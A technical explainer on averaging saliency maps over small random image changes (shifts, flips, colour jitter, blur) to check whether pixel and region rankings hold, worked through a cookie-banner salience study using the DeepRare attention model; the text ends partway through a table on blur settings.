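# Averaging saliency maps over small random image changes to test whether their rankings hold

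## What a saliency map measures and why small image changes move it

A saliency map is an array that gives each pixel of an image a score for importance or prominence. It usually appears as a heatmap, or as a grey picture in which bright areas have high scores. Researchers and designers use saliency maps to study human vision, lay out pages, compress images and inspect what an image classifier has learned. They often use the scores to rank parts of an image, for example to judge that one button stands out more than another or that certain pixels mattered most.

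Moving an image by one pixel, or changing its colours too slightly for anyone to notice, alters the scores in its saliency map and can reverse the ranking of two scores that are close together. One response is to make many slightly altered copies of the image, compute a map for each, and average the maps. Comparing the individual maps also shows how often the ranking changes.

### Two kinds of map

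The term "saliency map" refers to two kinds of heatmap that can look much alike. An attention model produces a map that predicts which parts of an image draw human attention. An attribution method produces a map that shows which pixels a classifier's output depended on.

*DeepRare* (Kong, Mancas and colleagues, 2021) describes an attention model of the same name. The model passes an image through a neural network built to recognise objects, finds the parts whose features are uncommon within that image, and gives them high scores, on the theory that rare things catch the eye. In a picture of blue bars with a single red one, the red bar gets the highest score. Many other attention models learn from recordings of eye movements instead.

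The simplest attribution method uses a gradient, which measures how much an output would change if an input changed slightly. In *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), this is the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to every pixel. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, uses a late layer of the network, where each "feature map" shows where some learned pattern occurs. It weights these maps by their gradients, adds them up, keeps only the positive values and enlarges the coarse result to the size of the image. Other methods cover parts of the image and record how far the class score drops. The textbook describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at", but the phrase is figurative, and a person may look at a different part of the image.

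### What it means for a map to be correct

Researchers can check an attention model by recording where volunteers' eyes rest on an image (fixations) and comparing the model's map with those points. *AVAtt* (2026), a dataset of viewers looking at paintings, split each painting's viewers into random halves and scored every model against one half. The best model's map reached a correlation of 0.695 with that half, while a map made from the other half of the viewers reached 0.807, so other viewers' gaze was still a better predictor than any of the models.

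This check has its own weaknesses. Eye-tracking datasets typically have about 15 viewers per image, and researchers must smooth their scattered fixations into a continuous map before they can estimate how well people agree. In *Raising the Ceiling*, Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer (2026) improved the smoothing and raised the estimated agreement by a median of 5 to 15 per cent per image, depending on the benchmark. Models had beaten the old estimate on several benchmarks, which suggests it was too low. A model's score also depends on which images it was trained on. In *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias*, Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge trained a model on one eye-tracking dataset and applied it to others. The model lost more than 40 per cent of its information gain, a measure of how much better it predicts fixations than a general map of where people look in any picture. A good benchmark score is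 therefore weak evidence about a new kind of image, such as a web page, but researchers can test the model on such images by recruiting viewers.

Nothing comparable exists for an attribution method. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explainability Transfer?* that a ground truth independent of human judgement is rarely available outside synthetic images. Human gaze cannot supply one. For example, if a classifier has learned to recognise boats by the water around them, an attribution map that highlights the water is correct, even if every human viewer looks at the boat.

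Checking whether the map falls on the object has the same flaw, and the usual version of the test is also very easy to pass. A map passes as long as its highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the object. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, a random pixel passed about 61 per cent of the time. Grad-CAM passed on every image for three of the eight networks, yet only 51 to 60 per cent of its total score fell within the object's outline.

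Researchers can indirectly test a saliency map's faithfulness, meaning how well it identifies the pixels that influence the output. For instance, the deletion test in *FRInGe* (2026) replaces pixels with blurred versions, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and tracks how fast the classifier's confidence falls. The insertion test starts from the blurred image and restores pixels in the same order.

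### From scores to rankings

Both of those tests use the map only as a ranking of pixels. A second common form keeps only the top k per cent of pixels. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) takes the top 5 per cent under each attribution method and lets an attacker alter only those. The third form ranks regions that someone has marked by drawing a box around each object. The scores inside each box are reduced to one number, the region score, which is usually their mean or maximum. This choice can change the ranking, since a button with one very high-scoring corner may rank above another region by maximum but below it by mean.

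A ranking shows the order of scores but not how close they were. For example, a toy image might have two marked regions, left and right, with mean scores of 161 and 160 on a scale from 0 to 255. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports similar scores for two buttons on a real website. The left region ranks first by one point, or about 0.6 per cent. If a small change to the image lowers the left score by two points and leaves the right one alone, the order reverses. If it lowers both scores by ten points, the order holds, although the map has changed much more. Whether the order holds depends on how much the difference between the two scores changes, compared with the original gap. If the right region had scored 85, a two-point change in either score would not affect the order.

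Rankings of single pixels are even less stable. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a standard size for classifiers, has 50,176 of them. Even if their scores were spread evenly from 0 to 255, the gap between adjacent ranks would average about 0.005 points. Almost any disturbance will reorder pixels with adjacent ranks, and pixels near the cut-off will move in and out of the top 5 per cent.

### Why the scores move

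Two causes account for much of the movement, and one is specific to maps built from gradients. A gradient is the slope of the class score. Two nearly identical images can get nearly the same score but quite different gradients, just as two neighbouring points on a hillside can have nearly the same height but very different slopes. This is likely in the many networks built largely from units that pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. The class score in these networks is like a surface made of many flat facets, with the slope changing abruptly at every edge.

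*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) tracked the gradient at one pixel while moving between two images that look the same to a person. The gradient changed sharply along the way, even though the classifier gave the right answer throughout. The paper proposed averaging over noisy copies of the image as a remedy. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) analyzed a simplified one-layer network. In that network, the size of the weights and the curvature of the score (how quickly its slope changes) limit how far the map can move for a given change in the image, and higher curvature allows more movement.

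How far a saliency map moves depends on the network. Nishankar and colleagues scored this movement under small input changes, with lower scores meaning steadier maps. Plain gradient maps scored 0.77 on ResNet-50, a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image), and 2.69 on ViT-B/16, a transformer that cuts the image into patches. DeepRare doesn't have this particular problem because it computes no gradients.

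The other cause, coarse sampling, affects both kinds of map. A convolutional network shrinks the image in stages. A typical pooling layer replaces each two-by-two block of values with the largest value, and later layers receive only the result. If the image shifts by one pixel, each block covers different content, but after a shift of two pixels the blocks line up with the old content again. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern when they shifted images of handwritten digits. The accuracy of a small network rose and fell with a period equal to the size of the pooling block.

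Deeper layers have coarser grids. VGG16, one of the networks that supply DeepRare with features, halves the grid's resolution four times before its last group of layers, so neighboring cells there are 16 pixels apart in the image. Grad-CAM on several of the networks in the Nishankar benchmark starts from a grid of 7 by 7 cells for the whole image, so each cell is 32 pixels wide. A shift too small for a viewer to notice can determine whether a small button falls within one such cell or straddles two.

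*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) traced the problem to neglect of a signal-processing rule, which is to blur before subsampling (keeping only some of the values). In one of its tests, with images at a size not used in training, a one-pixel shift changed the prediction about 15 per cent of the time. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) added this blur and got steadier outputs, but for atypical images a one-pixel shift could still change the blurred networks' top prediction up to 20 per cent of the time.

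The two causes can also combine. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a blank image and a single layer that moves across it two pixels at a time. The gradient is +1 at three pixels in every four and −1 at the fourth. Since all the pixels in the image are identical, this pattern comes from the grid along which the layer moves.

### When a map should change

A good map should stay the same under some image changes and move under others. A map is invariant under a change if it stays the same when the image changes. For example, if every hue in the toy image shifts by a barely visible amount, the left region should still score about 161. A map is equivariant if it moves exactly as the image moves. After a mirror flip, the object that was on the left is on the right, and its score of 161 should move with it. A program that compared the two maps position by position would report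 a large change, even though the scores had only moved with the objects.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) argue that if moving the image leaves the classifier's prediction unchanged, a faithful attribution map should move with the image. Real classifiers are only roughly invariant, and their maps can fail to move with the image even when their predictions barely change. As one of the paper's networks trained, its predictions remained almost unchanged under rotations and reflections, while the equivariance of its gradients (how closely they moved with the image) collapsed.

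How an attention model's scores should change when the content of a picture shifts depends on where people look. Viewers tend to look towards the middle of a picture, and some models, including the one by Kümmerer and colleagues, build in that tendency. The middle does not move with the content, so a large shift should change such a model's scores, but a shift of a pixel or two should hardly matter.

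### The procedure and its two purposes

The method takes five steps:

1. Perturb the image: make a copy with a small random change, such as a shift, a mirror flip, colour jitter, blur or added noise.
2. Compute the saliency map of the copy. The copy and its map together make one draw.
3. Align the map by undoing any shift or flip, so that the same pixel position refers to the same content in every draw. Recolouring, blur and noise need no undoing.
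4. Average the aligned maps of many draws, pixel by pixel.
5. Compare the ranking in the averaged map with the ranking in each separate draw.

Five invented draws for the toy image show what comes out.

| Draw | Left region | Right region | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 163 | 159 | Left |
| 2 | 158 | 161 | Right |
| 3 | 162 | 160 | Left |
| 4 | 160 | 162 | Right |
| 5 | 164 | 158 | Left |
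| Average | 161.4 | 160.0 | Left |

The averaged map in the bottom row is a steadier estimate because it depends less on where the original image happened to fall on the network's grid or on which facet of the score surface. In measurements by Nishankar and colleagues on ResNet-50, averaging with SmoothGrad lowered the instability score of plain gradient maps from 0.77 to 0.24. However, the averaged map describes a neighbourhood of near-identical images rather than the original image alone.

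The last column tests whether the ranking holds. The right region came out ahead in two of the five draws, contrary to the averaged order, a reversal rate of 40 per cent. Someone who computed a single map from one of these copies would have had a substantial chance of reporting the opposite result.

More draws give more precise estimates of the average lead and the reversal rate, but they do not make the ranking steadier from draw to draw. With a thousand draws, the average lead might settle at 1.4 points with very little uncertainty, and the right region could still rank higher in about 400 of them. The reversal rate depends on the image, the model and the perturbations. If an averaged map is published without the reversal rate, it looks equally clean whether the rate is zero or 40 per cent.

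## A complete example: which button on a cookie banner stands out

Washingtonpost.com has two almost equally salient buttons on its cookie banner, the notice that asks visitors for permission to collect personal data. Grossman and colleagues studied hundreds of such banners to find out whether the "accept" button stands out more than the buttons for refusing or managing settings.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) usually requires websites to get consent before they collect personal data. Many websites earn advertising money from that data, so they benefit when visitors accept. A site can follow the rules by offering "accept" and "reject" side by side and still nudge visitors by making "accept" more prominent. This is called aesthetic manipulation. Earlier surveys looked for one form of it, a highlighted accept button. Grossman and colleagues used an attention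 model to also measure the effects of a button's size and position.

In December 2024 they took screenshots of the landing pages of about 2,500 websites, visiting each site through one internet address in Paris and another in New York. They sorted the banners by hand into 17 designs and drew a box around each button. The main analysis covers 894 banners that had accept, reject and manage buttons and that they judged to comply with the GDPR. A site could contribute two banners, one from each address.

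### How DeepRare scores a pixel

According to Numediart's *VisualAttention-RareFamily*, the project page for DeepRare, a feature attracts attention only by being rare, so a red button stands out on a white page but not on a page full of red buttons. Mancas, Kong and Gosselin (2020) describe the first version of the algorithm in *Visual Attention*, and the steps that Grossman and colleagues describe match it closely.

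The calculation starts from VGG16, which has 13 convolutional layers in five blocks. The early layers respond to simple features such as edges and colours, and the later ones to larger patterns. Each layer produces between 64 and 512 feature maps, which makes 4,224 in all, and DeepRare first treats every map separately. It sorts the map's pixels into 11 bins by value and works out p(i), the share of pixels that fall in bin i. Every pixel in that bin then gets the rarity

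R(i) = −log p(i).

If 99 per cent of the pixels fall in one bin and 1 per cent in another, the common pixels get a rarity of 0.01 and the rare ones 4.6, using natural logarithms.

A button's rarity therefore depends on the rest of the page. Suppose the rare 1 per cent are the pixels of a red button, and the site adds a large red photograph, so that the same bin now holds 20 per cent of the page. The button's rarity drops from 4.6 to 1.6, although the button itself hasn't changed. Small perturbations can also change DeepRare's scores because the bins have hard edges, so a slight change of colour can push a pixel's value into the next bin and change its rarity abruptly.

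DeepRare then merges the 4,224 rarity maps in stages. Within each layer, it adds the maps, giving each a weight that depends on the squared difference between its highest value and its mean. A map with one small, very rare patch gets a large weight, while a map with half its pixels in each of two bins gets zero weight because all its pixels are equally rare. This leaves 13 maps, one per layer. The same kind of weighted sum within each block reduces them to five. DeepRare adds those five and rescales the total to run from 0 to 255. The highest-scoring pixel on a page gets 255 however rare or common its features are, so a score of 200 on one page does not mean the same as 200 on another.

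Grossman and colleagues chose DeepRare because it needs no training on eye-tracking data, which would have been expensive to collect for cookie banners. They also cite evidence that it works better than other models on unfamiliar kinds of image. Some of that evidence comes from artificial pictures with one odd item among many similar ones. Mancas and colleagues tested whether following the peaks of a model's saliency map in order would lead to the odd item. This located 87 per cent of the odd items with DeepRare, compared with 65 and 44 per cent with two models trained on gaze data. A cookie banner with a brightly coloured button beside a plain one is somewhat similar to these pictures.

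DeepRare does less well on ordinary photographs. On one dataset tested by Kong and colleagues, the first version's maps had a correlation of 0.55 with viewers' gaze, compared with 0.77 for a trained model. An updated version reached 0.59, which rose to 0.66 with added information about things people habitually look at, such as text and people. The model on its own was therefore missing part of what draws the eye. How well DeepRare predicts gaze on a cookie banner is unknown, because web pages contain a lot of text and none of the test datasets consisted of web pages.

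### From pixel scores to a verdict

Grossman and colleagues give these scores for the Washington Post banner:

| Button | Mean score | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 161.6 | 255 |
| Reject | 160.9 | 252 |
| Manage settings | 84.5 | 169 |

The manage button is far behind on both measures. Accept leads reject by only 0.4 per cent on the mean and 1.2 per cent on the maximum. Accept is above reject, so the gap could be a real effect of position or noise in the model's output. The authors could not tell which, and they introduced perturbations to reduce the noise.

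For each screenshot they made 32 altered copies. Every copy had a separate 50 per cent chance of receiving each of five changes:

- a shift of up to 15 pixels in either direction along each axis
- a flip over the horizontal axis
- a flip over the vertical axis
- random changes of up to 2 per cent in brightness, contrast, hue and saturation
- a Gaussian blur with a kernel three pixels wide and a standard deviation of at most 0.02 pixels

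The authors chose to make 32 copies because five yes-or-no choices allow 32 combinations. But the choices are random, so the 32 copies will contain only about 20 different combinations on average. The 2 per cent limit on the colour changes comes from vision research, where it is roughly the smallest difference in brightness or contrast that people notice. The blur is so narrow that it may change nothing.

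The paper's main text describes averaging the scores of individual pixels across the copies, but Appendix B describes averaging the scores of whole buttons. These methods can give different results when the button score includes a maximum. The paper also doesn't explain how the shifted and flipped maps were matched to the boxes around the buttons. Someone repeating the study would have to decide both points.

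A button's final score is the sum of its normalised mean and normalised maximum. The authors use both because they capture different things. The paper doesn't give the normalisation formula, but dividing each value by 255 shows roughly how the sum works. The Washington Post's accept button would score 161.6/255 + 255/255, or 1.634, its reject button 1.619 and its manage settings button 0.994.

The authors counted a banner as manipulative only if accept scored at least 7 per cent higher than each of the other buttons. Here accept scores 64 per cent higher than manage settings but only 0.9 per cent higher than reject, so the banner would not count. They quote the Washington Post scores before they introduce the perturbations and give no averaged scores for the same page, so a reader can't tell whether accept kept its small lead.

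### What the study found

Accept was the most salient button by at least the required 7 per cent on 38.0 per cent of the compliant banners. On almost half, no button led by that much.

| Button leading by at least 7% | All 894 banners | EU websites (611) | Non-EU websites (283) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 38.0% | 42.4% | 28.6% |
| Reject | 7.6% | 7.2% | 8.5% |
| Manage | 6.2% | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| None | 48.2% | 45.2% | 54.8% |

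The authors suggest that EU websites rely more on prominent accept buttons because the law prohibits cruder methods, such as offering no reject button. Visitors from New York also saw prominent accept buttons more often than visitors from Paris (44.6 against 34.7 per cent). Part of that difference comes from the mix of sites, since non-EU websites seldom showed New York visitors a compliant banner. After accounting for the websites' location, the authors found that the visitor's location had no statistically significant effect on the button scores.

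The figures for reject and manage buttons help check the result. A website has little reason to make "reject" its most prominent button, so the authors attribute most of those cases to accidents of design, and they acknowledge that some accept buttons will also lead by accident. Errors in the model could produce such leads too, but random errors should put reject ahead about as often as accept. Accept led on about 340 banners and reject on about 68, a ratio of five to one that noise in individual scores can't explain. The overall finding is therefore more secure than the result for any single banner.

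A consistent bias in the model could still inflate the total. If DeepRare overrated buttons in a certain position, and websites usually put the accept button there, the error would favour accept on most sites. Averaging over flips should even out a bias toward the left or right, but not one toward the middle of the page, because flipping doesn't change a button's distance from the centre.

A separate analysis by Grossman and colleagues gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. They tested which design features were associated with a high score in 1,621 banners with at least two buttons. On a scale from 0 to 1, an increase of one standard deviation in contrast with the banner was associated with a score 0.105 higher, and the same increase in distance from the centre of the page with a score 0.084 lower. Buttons in an upper corner of the banner scored 0.157 lower than others, and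 links scored lower than ordinary buttons.

The authors conclude that placement is a form of aesthetic manipulation that earlier surveys missed. That may be right, but the analysis explains DeepRare's scores and contains no data on where visitors looked. Position can also affect those scores for technical reasons. Cookie banners often lie along the edge of a page, and in the picture of blue bars with one red bar, Kong and colleagues found edge effects in the deepest block of layers strong enough to hide the red bar at that level.

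Grossman and colleagues also ran an older method, which uses only the buttons' greyscale contrast, on the same 894 banners and found manipulation on 27.0 per cent of them. A statistical test for paired results showed that the gap between 27.0 and 38.0 per cent was very unlikely to be due to chance, and they take it as evidence that earlier studies undercounted manipulation.

However, the test shows only that the two methods give different totals. The contrast method could be missing real cases, or DeepRare could be flagging buttons that no visitor would find more prominent. Finding out which is true would take data from people. Contrast also explains much of the variation in DeepRare's own scores. Brightness and contrast, together with allowances for differences between websites, accounted for 77 per cent of it, and adding size, position and the other design features raised this to 83.5 per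 cent.

### Where the 7 per cent comes from

The threshold comes from research on human vision. Under Weber's law, the smallest change people can notice in a stimulus, called the just-noticeable difference, is a fixed percentage of the stimulus's original strength. Grossman and colleagues cite values from 1.6 per cent for contrast to 6.8 per cent for angular size (how large an object appears to the eye). Nobody has measured the value for salience, so they chose 7 per cent, just above the top of that range, and called it conservative.

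The step from contrast or size to a DeepRare score is weak. Contrast is a physical quantity, and a 7 per cent difference in it has a definite meaning, but a percentage difference between two saliency scores depends on how the model processes its output. The updated DeepRare squares its scores at the end because Kong and colleagues found that this slightly improved the match with human gaze. Squaring keeps the order of any two pixels but turns a 7 per cent gap into 14.5 per cent. The description by Grossman and colleagues includes no such step. If they had squared the scores, many smaller differences would have passed the same 7 per cent threshold.

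They support the threshold with two banners. On one, the accept and reject buttons have identical formatting, and their scores differ by 0.15 per cent. Without a threshold, the method would count this banner as manipulative. On the other, the accept button is clearly highlighted but scores only 8.6 per cent above the others, so a threshold of 9 per cent would miss it. The examples show that some threshold is necessary and that it can be set too high, but they don't justify 7 per cent in particular, since any value between 0.15 and 8.6 per cent would separate the two banners. The authors also plot how the share of manipulative banners changes for thresholds up to 10 per cent, and they advise other users to choose a value that suits their purpose.

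Even a well-founded perceptual threshold would not measure how stable the ranking is. Suppose accept leads by 8 per cent on average on two banners, but the lead stays between 7 and 9 per cent in all 32 copies of the first and ranges from 36 per cent ahead to 20 per cent behind in copies of the second. Both banners pass the threshold, but a single copy of the second could easily have put reject first. Grossman and colleagues wanted to label a banner only when they were confident that the difference was real, which also depends on this variation between copies.

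### What the averages leave out

The paper reports neither the spread of a button's scores across the 32 copies nor the reversal rate. The authors marked the question about error bars in the paper's checklist as not applicable. But scoring the buttons in each copy, as Appendix B describes, produces 32 scores for every button, so they could have counted the reversals without running the model again.

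It is also unclear how much the averaging changed the results. The authors analysed design features using the original screenshots, because some of the perturbations alter the features they were studying, such as brightness. They therefore had scores from both original and perturbed images for the compliant banners, but they do not compare the two. A comparison could have shown whether the 38.0 per cent figure would have been much the same without perturbation, or whether many banners crossed the threshold in either direction.

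The study includes no eye-tracking on banners either. When Grossman and colleagues published it in conference proceedings in May 2026, the main results still came from DeepRare alone. They suggest that other researchers record viewers' gaze on the study's screenshots to test whether people look first, or longest, at the buttons the model ranks highest.

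## Choosing the perturbations and their size

A useful perturbation changes what the model computes without changing the correct map, apart from any movement the map should share with the image. If the correct map does change, a reversed ranking may be correct for the new image. A perturbation that doesn't affect the model's computation gives the original ranking on every draw, so the ranking looks stable even though it hasn't been tested.

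For an attention model, the correct map shows where people look, so a perturbation is safe if viewers would look at the same things in the altered copy. Only eye tracking on altered copies can confirm whether they do. But a change that viewers can't notice is unlikely to redirect their gaze, so detection thresholds, such as 2 per cent for brightness, are a reasonable starting point. Visible grain, heavy blur or a mirrored page needs more justification.

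Perturbations are harder to choose for attribution because a correct map describes what the network uses. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* that a classifier can keep its prediction after a flip while relying on a different part of the picture, in which case a faithful map should change too. So although a large fall in the class score means that the perturbation is too strong, a steady score doesn't prove that the network is still using the same pixels. Every map should also explain the same class, even if another class scores higher in some copies, because otherwise the average would mix explanations of different classes.

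### Shifts

Shifting the image tests whether the ranking depends on where the picture falls on the network's internal grid. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* gives the example of the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Pooling that keeps the larger value of each pair produces 0, 1, 0, 1, but if the row first moves by one place, it produces 1, 1, 1, 1. The alternating pattern disappears and the mean rises from 0.5 to 1. This is an example of aliasing, in which detail too fine for the coarser grid disappears or turns into a false pattern.

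Blurring before discarding values changes the two results to 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. Both now have a mean of 0.75, but the maximum still drops from 1 to 0.75, so a region score based on the maximum would change.

In a deep network the blur is only a partial remedy, because later steps can undo its effect. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* gives the example of a single bright point on a grid that is blurred and then halved in size. Depending on the point's position, the result is 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0. Both add up to 8, but a unit that passes on only values above 5 produces nothing in the first case and 6 in the second. The paper also reports tests of classifiers trained on features from successive layers of three networks. A one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5 per cent of the time with features from early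 layers, and the rate rose with depth. Grad-CAM, which uses a late layer, may therefore be more sensitive to shifts than a map that also uses early layers.

The grid also determines a sensible shift size. VGG16's deepest cells are 16 pixels apart, so a shift of exactly 16 pixels moves the features along with the picture and tests little except the edges. Whole-pixel shifts from −8 to 7 along each axis cover every alignment of the picture with the grid, and a network with cells 32 pixels wide needs −16 to 15. The 15-pixel limit in the cookie-banner study covers them all for VGG16, provided the network receives the screenshot at full size. On a screenshot 1,366 pixels wide, 15 pixels is about 1 per cent of the width, which is unlikely to matter to a viewer.

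This calculation changes if software resizes the image after the shift. Shrinking a screenshot from 1,344 to 224 pixels across turns a 15-pixel shift into 2.5 pixels, which reaches only a few of the alignments. It is simpler to resize first and shift afterwards, though fractions of a pixel can matter too. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) tested a transformer, XCiT-Small, with random shifts in which pixels leaving one side re-enter on the other. Its prediction stayed the same for 91.4 per cent of images. A variant built to withstand whole-pixel shifts scored 100 per cent on that test but 94.0 per cent when the shifts included half-pixels. The paper's own redesign scored above 99 per cent on both, with almost the same accuracy as the original network.

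A model's predicted class can stay the same under a small image change even when its features shift. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved 1,000 photographs by a pixel and tested DINOv2, a large pretrained image model. The predicted class stayed the same 97.6 per cent of the time. They also used the model's features to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, and this match stayed the same only 84.8 per cent of the time. The second test is demanding because two candidates may be almost tied for the best match. The same problem arises when comparing two buttons with nearly equal saliency scores, so a stable class label is little evidence that their ranking will hold.

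### Filling the gap at the edge

Shifting an image 15 pixels to the right leaves 15 empty columns on the left that have to be filled. Black is a poor choice for a white web page because it creates a strong edge that isn't in the original. If a page 768 pixels high is shifted down by 15 pixels, the empty strip along the top covers 2 per cent of the area. If the pixels in that strip shared a bin in one of DeepRare's feature maps, their rarity would be 3.9, close to the 4.6 of a feature covering 1 per cent of the page.

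The strip can affect the scores of distant buttons. If it becomes the highest-scoring area, DeepRare's rescaling lowers every button's score. The order of the buttons may hold, but the differences between their scores shrink, and averaging would mix copies with different scales. A bright band in the map along the side that the picture moved away from is a sign of this problem. Grossman and colleagues don't say how they filled the strip.

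Wrapping the image around avoids the blank strip left by a shift, but it can move part of a banner from the bottom of the page to the top. Repeating the outermost row or column works well on a plain background but badly where that row or column cuts through text. The cleanest option is to capture a slightly larger screenshot and crop each copy from a different position, so that the new pixels at the edges come from the page itself. Shifman and Weiss shifted their photographs this way, cropping 224-pixel squares from 256-pixel images, and used only images in which the whole object stayed in view.

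Even real pixels brought in at the border have some effect. One of the networks tested gives the same output under any whole-pixel shift with wrapping. But when a one-pixel shift brought in a new column or row from the larger photograph, the network's closest match changed 3.5 per cent of the time. With a nine-pixel shift, it changed 12.2 per cent of the time. A shift should therefore be no larger than the grid requires.

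*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* is weak evidence against black borders, because most of the difference it found between cropped photographs and photographs on a black background seems to come from the photographs' unusual size. For one version of the network ResNet50, a one-pixel shift changed the prediction 14 per cent of the time with cropped photographs and 29 per cent with photographs on a black background. But the black-background test also shrank the photographs to 100 pixels along the shorter side. In tests at different sizes, the rate fell from about 30 per cent to about 10 per cent as the photographs approached the usual size for the networks.

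### Flips

Flips have no adjustable strength. Their names are easy to confuse because a horizontal flip mirrors the image over its vertical axis, swapping left and right. A vertical flip swaps top and bottom.

Horizontal flips test whether the model favours one side. They suit photographs of animals or furniture, where the mirror image is as plausible as the original, and developers often include them in training. On a web page, they also reverse the text. If a network has learned to respond to letters, it may respond less strongly to a mirrored "Accept all", and the drop may be larger for buttons with long labels than for those with short ones. Vertical flips are riskier, because few training photographs are upside down and networks are least stable on images unlike those they learned from.

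If viewers start at the top left of a page, they will look at different things on a mirrored copy, so the correct map for the copy is not the mirror image of the original map. An attention model that has learned this habit should change its ranking when the page is flipped. Flips can't reveal a bias toward the middle of the page.

A user can average the flipped and unflipped copies separately to find out why a flip changes the ranking. If the same button always ranks higher on the left than on the right, its position is affecting the result. If a button ranks lower under both kinds of flip, its text may be responsible, and blanking out the labels before flipping would test that. A flip can also change how the content lines up with the grid. A page 1,366 pixels wide is 85 blocks of 16 pixels with 6 left over, so the blocks cover different parts of the content once it is mirrored. Padding the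 page to a multiple of 16 before flipping removes this effect.

Jiao and colleagues measured how badly attribution can fail under a horizontal flip. Their attribution method divides the image into pieces and adds them one by one until the classifier is confident enough in its original prediction. They ran it on each image and its flipped copy and compared the two selected regions. The basic score is the area the regions share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 means identical regions and 0 means no overlap. If together they cover more than two-thirds of the image, the score is multiplied by the share of the image left uncovered, so that a method can't score well by selecting nearly everything. The comparison makes sense only if the second region is flipped back first, although the definition omits this step.

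On ViT-B/16, the stability score was just 0.14. Further training that penalised the network when the pieces selected in the original were not the best choices in the flipped copy raised the score to 0.27, while accuracy fell from 93.6 to 93.3 per cent. Two earlier training methods that aimed for consistent gradient-based maps left the score at 0.13 or 0.14.

Part of the gain could come from smaller regions. In one of the paper's tables, the average region shrank from 55 per cent of the image to 31 per cent, while other tables give 24 or 37 per cent for the same model. Two regions that each cover 55 per cent of the image, with only chance overlap, share 30 per cent of it and together cover 80 per cent. Their basic score is 0.38, which the penalty reduces to 0.08. Two regions of 31 per cent with chance overlap score 0.18 and incur no penalty. Shrinking the regions can therefore more than double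 the score without making their positions more consistent.

That is probably not the whole explanation. In another experiment the authors trained with only one part of their objective, and stability reached 0.25 even though the average region still covered 55 per cent of the image. The trained network also did much better on the insertion and deletion tests. Even so, 0.27 is low. If the two regions have so little in common, an average of the original and flipped maps may describe neither region well, so the user should inspect the two maps separately before combining them.

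### Colour changes

Colour jitter randomly alters brightness, contrast, hue or saturation while leaving every object in place. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) write in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* that this can reveal whether a model relies on the structure of an image or on incidental colour, and they mention microscope images of tissue as one use. If a classifier identifies diseased cells by their shape, a slight colour change should not alter its attribution map much.

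Colour can also be evidence for the class. A classifier that separates ripe tomatoes from unripe ones should respond to a change from red toward green. If the class score falls steadily as the hue moves in one direction, the jitter is changing the answer and should be smaller.

Randomly brightening and darkening a white web page by equal percentages makes it slightly darker on average. Image files usually store each colour channel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and white is already at 255. Brightening it by 2 per cent would give 260, which software clips back to 255, while darkening it by 2 per cent gives 250. With changes spread evenly between −2 and +2 per cent, white averages 253.7 and a mid-grey button stays near 128, so the contrast between them falls by about 1 per cent. Pixels with values below 25 don't change at all, because 2 per cent of their value is less than half a step and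 disappears in rounding.

Hue and saturation changes don't affect grey pixels, because a pixel with equal amounts of red, green and blue has no hue to rotate and no saturation to adjust. On a banner with a blue accept button and a grey reject button, a hue change alters only the accept button. If the buttons' ranking then reverses, the reversal might come entirely from that button. A user who assumes that both buttons were perturbed will misjudge how stable the ranking is.

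Two per cent also means different things for different settings. The banner study applied its brightness and contrast threshold to hue as well. For hue, 2 per cent of the full colour circle is 7.2 degrees, and a threshold for brightness and contrast is no evidence that people would miss such a change. It is safer to set each limit separately, compare copies made at those limits side by side with the original, and count the pixels that changed in each region.

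### Blur

Blurring an image tests whether a ranking depends on the finest detail, such as thin lettering or a one-pixel border. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, with weights that fall with distance. The kernel size sets the width of the square of pixels included in the average, and sigma, the standard deviation, sets how quickly the weights fall.

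Grossman and colleagues used the GaussianBlur function from torchvision, an image-processing library, with a kernel three pixels wide and a sigma of no more than 0.02. PyTorch's *GaussianBlur* documentation defines sigma as the standard deviation used to create the kernel. A bug report on GitHub quotes the line of code that calculates the weights before the function scales them to add up to 1:

weight = exp(−0.5 × (x / sigma)²)

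Here x is the offset from the central pixel, and is −1, 0 or 1 in a three-pixel kernel. The centre gets a weight of exp(0), which is 1. With sigma at 0.02, each neighbour gets exp(−0.5 × 50²), or exp(−1250).

That is about 10 to the power of −543, which rounds to zero in standard computer number formats. The kernel is then 0, 1, 0, and the blurred image is identical to the original. A smaller sigma makes the number even smaller. Unless the code used a different value from the one in the appendix, the blur did not change the images.

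A PyTorch forum thread, *torchvision.transforms.GaussianBlur occasionally returns its input unchanged, and doesn't behave deterministically*, shows the same effect at a larger setting. A user had blurred 64 copies of an image with randomly chosen sigmas and found that about two came back unchanged. K. Frank replied with a test at a sigma of 0.1, the bottom of the function's default range, where a neighbour's weight was only 1.9 × 10⁻²². The same formula shows how large sigma must be before a three-pixel blur has any effect:

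| Sigma, in pixels | Weight of each neighbour in a row | Change beside a black–white edge, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.004 | 1 |
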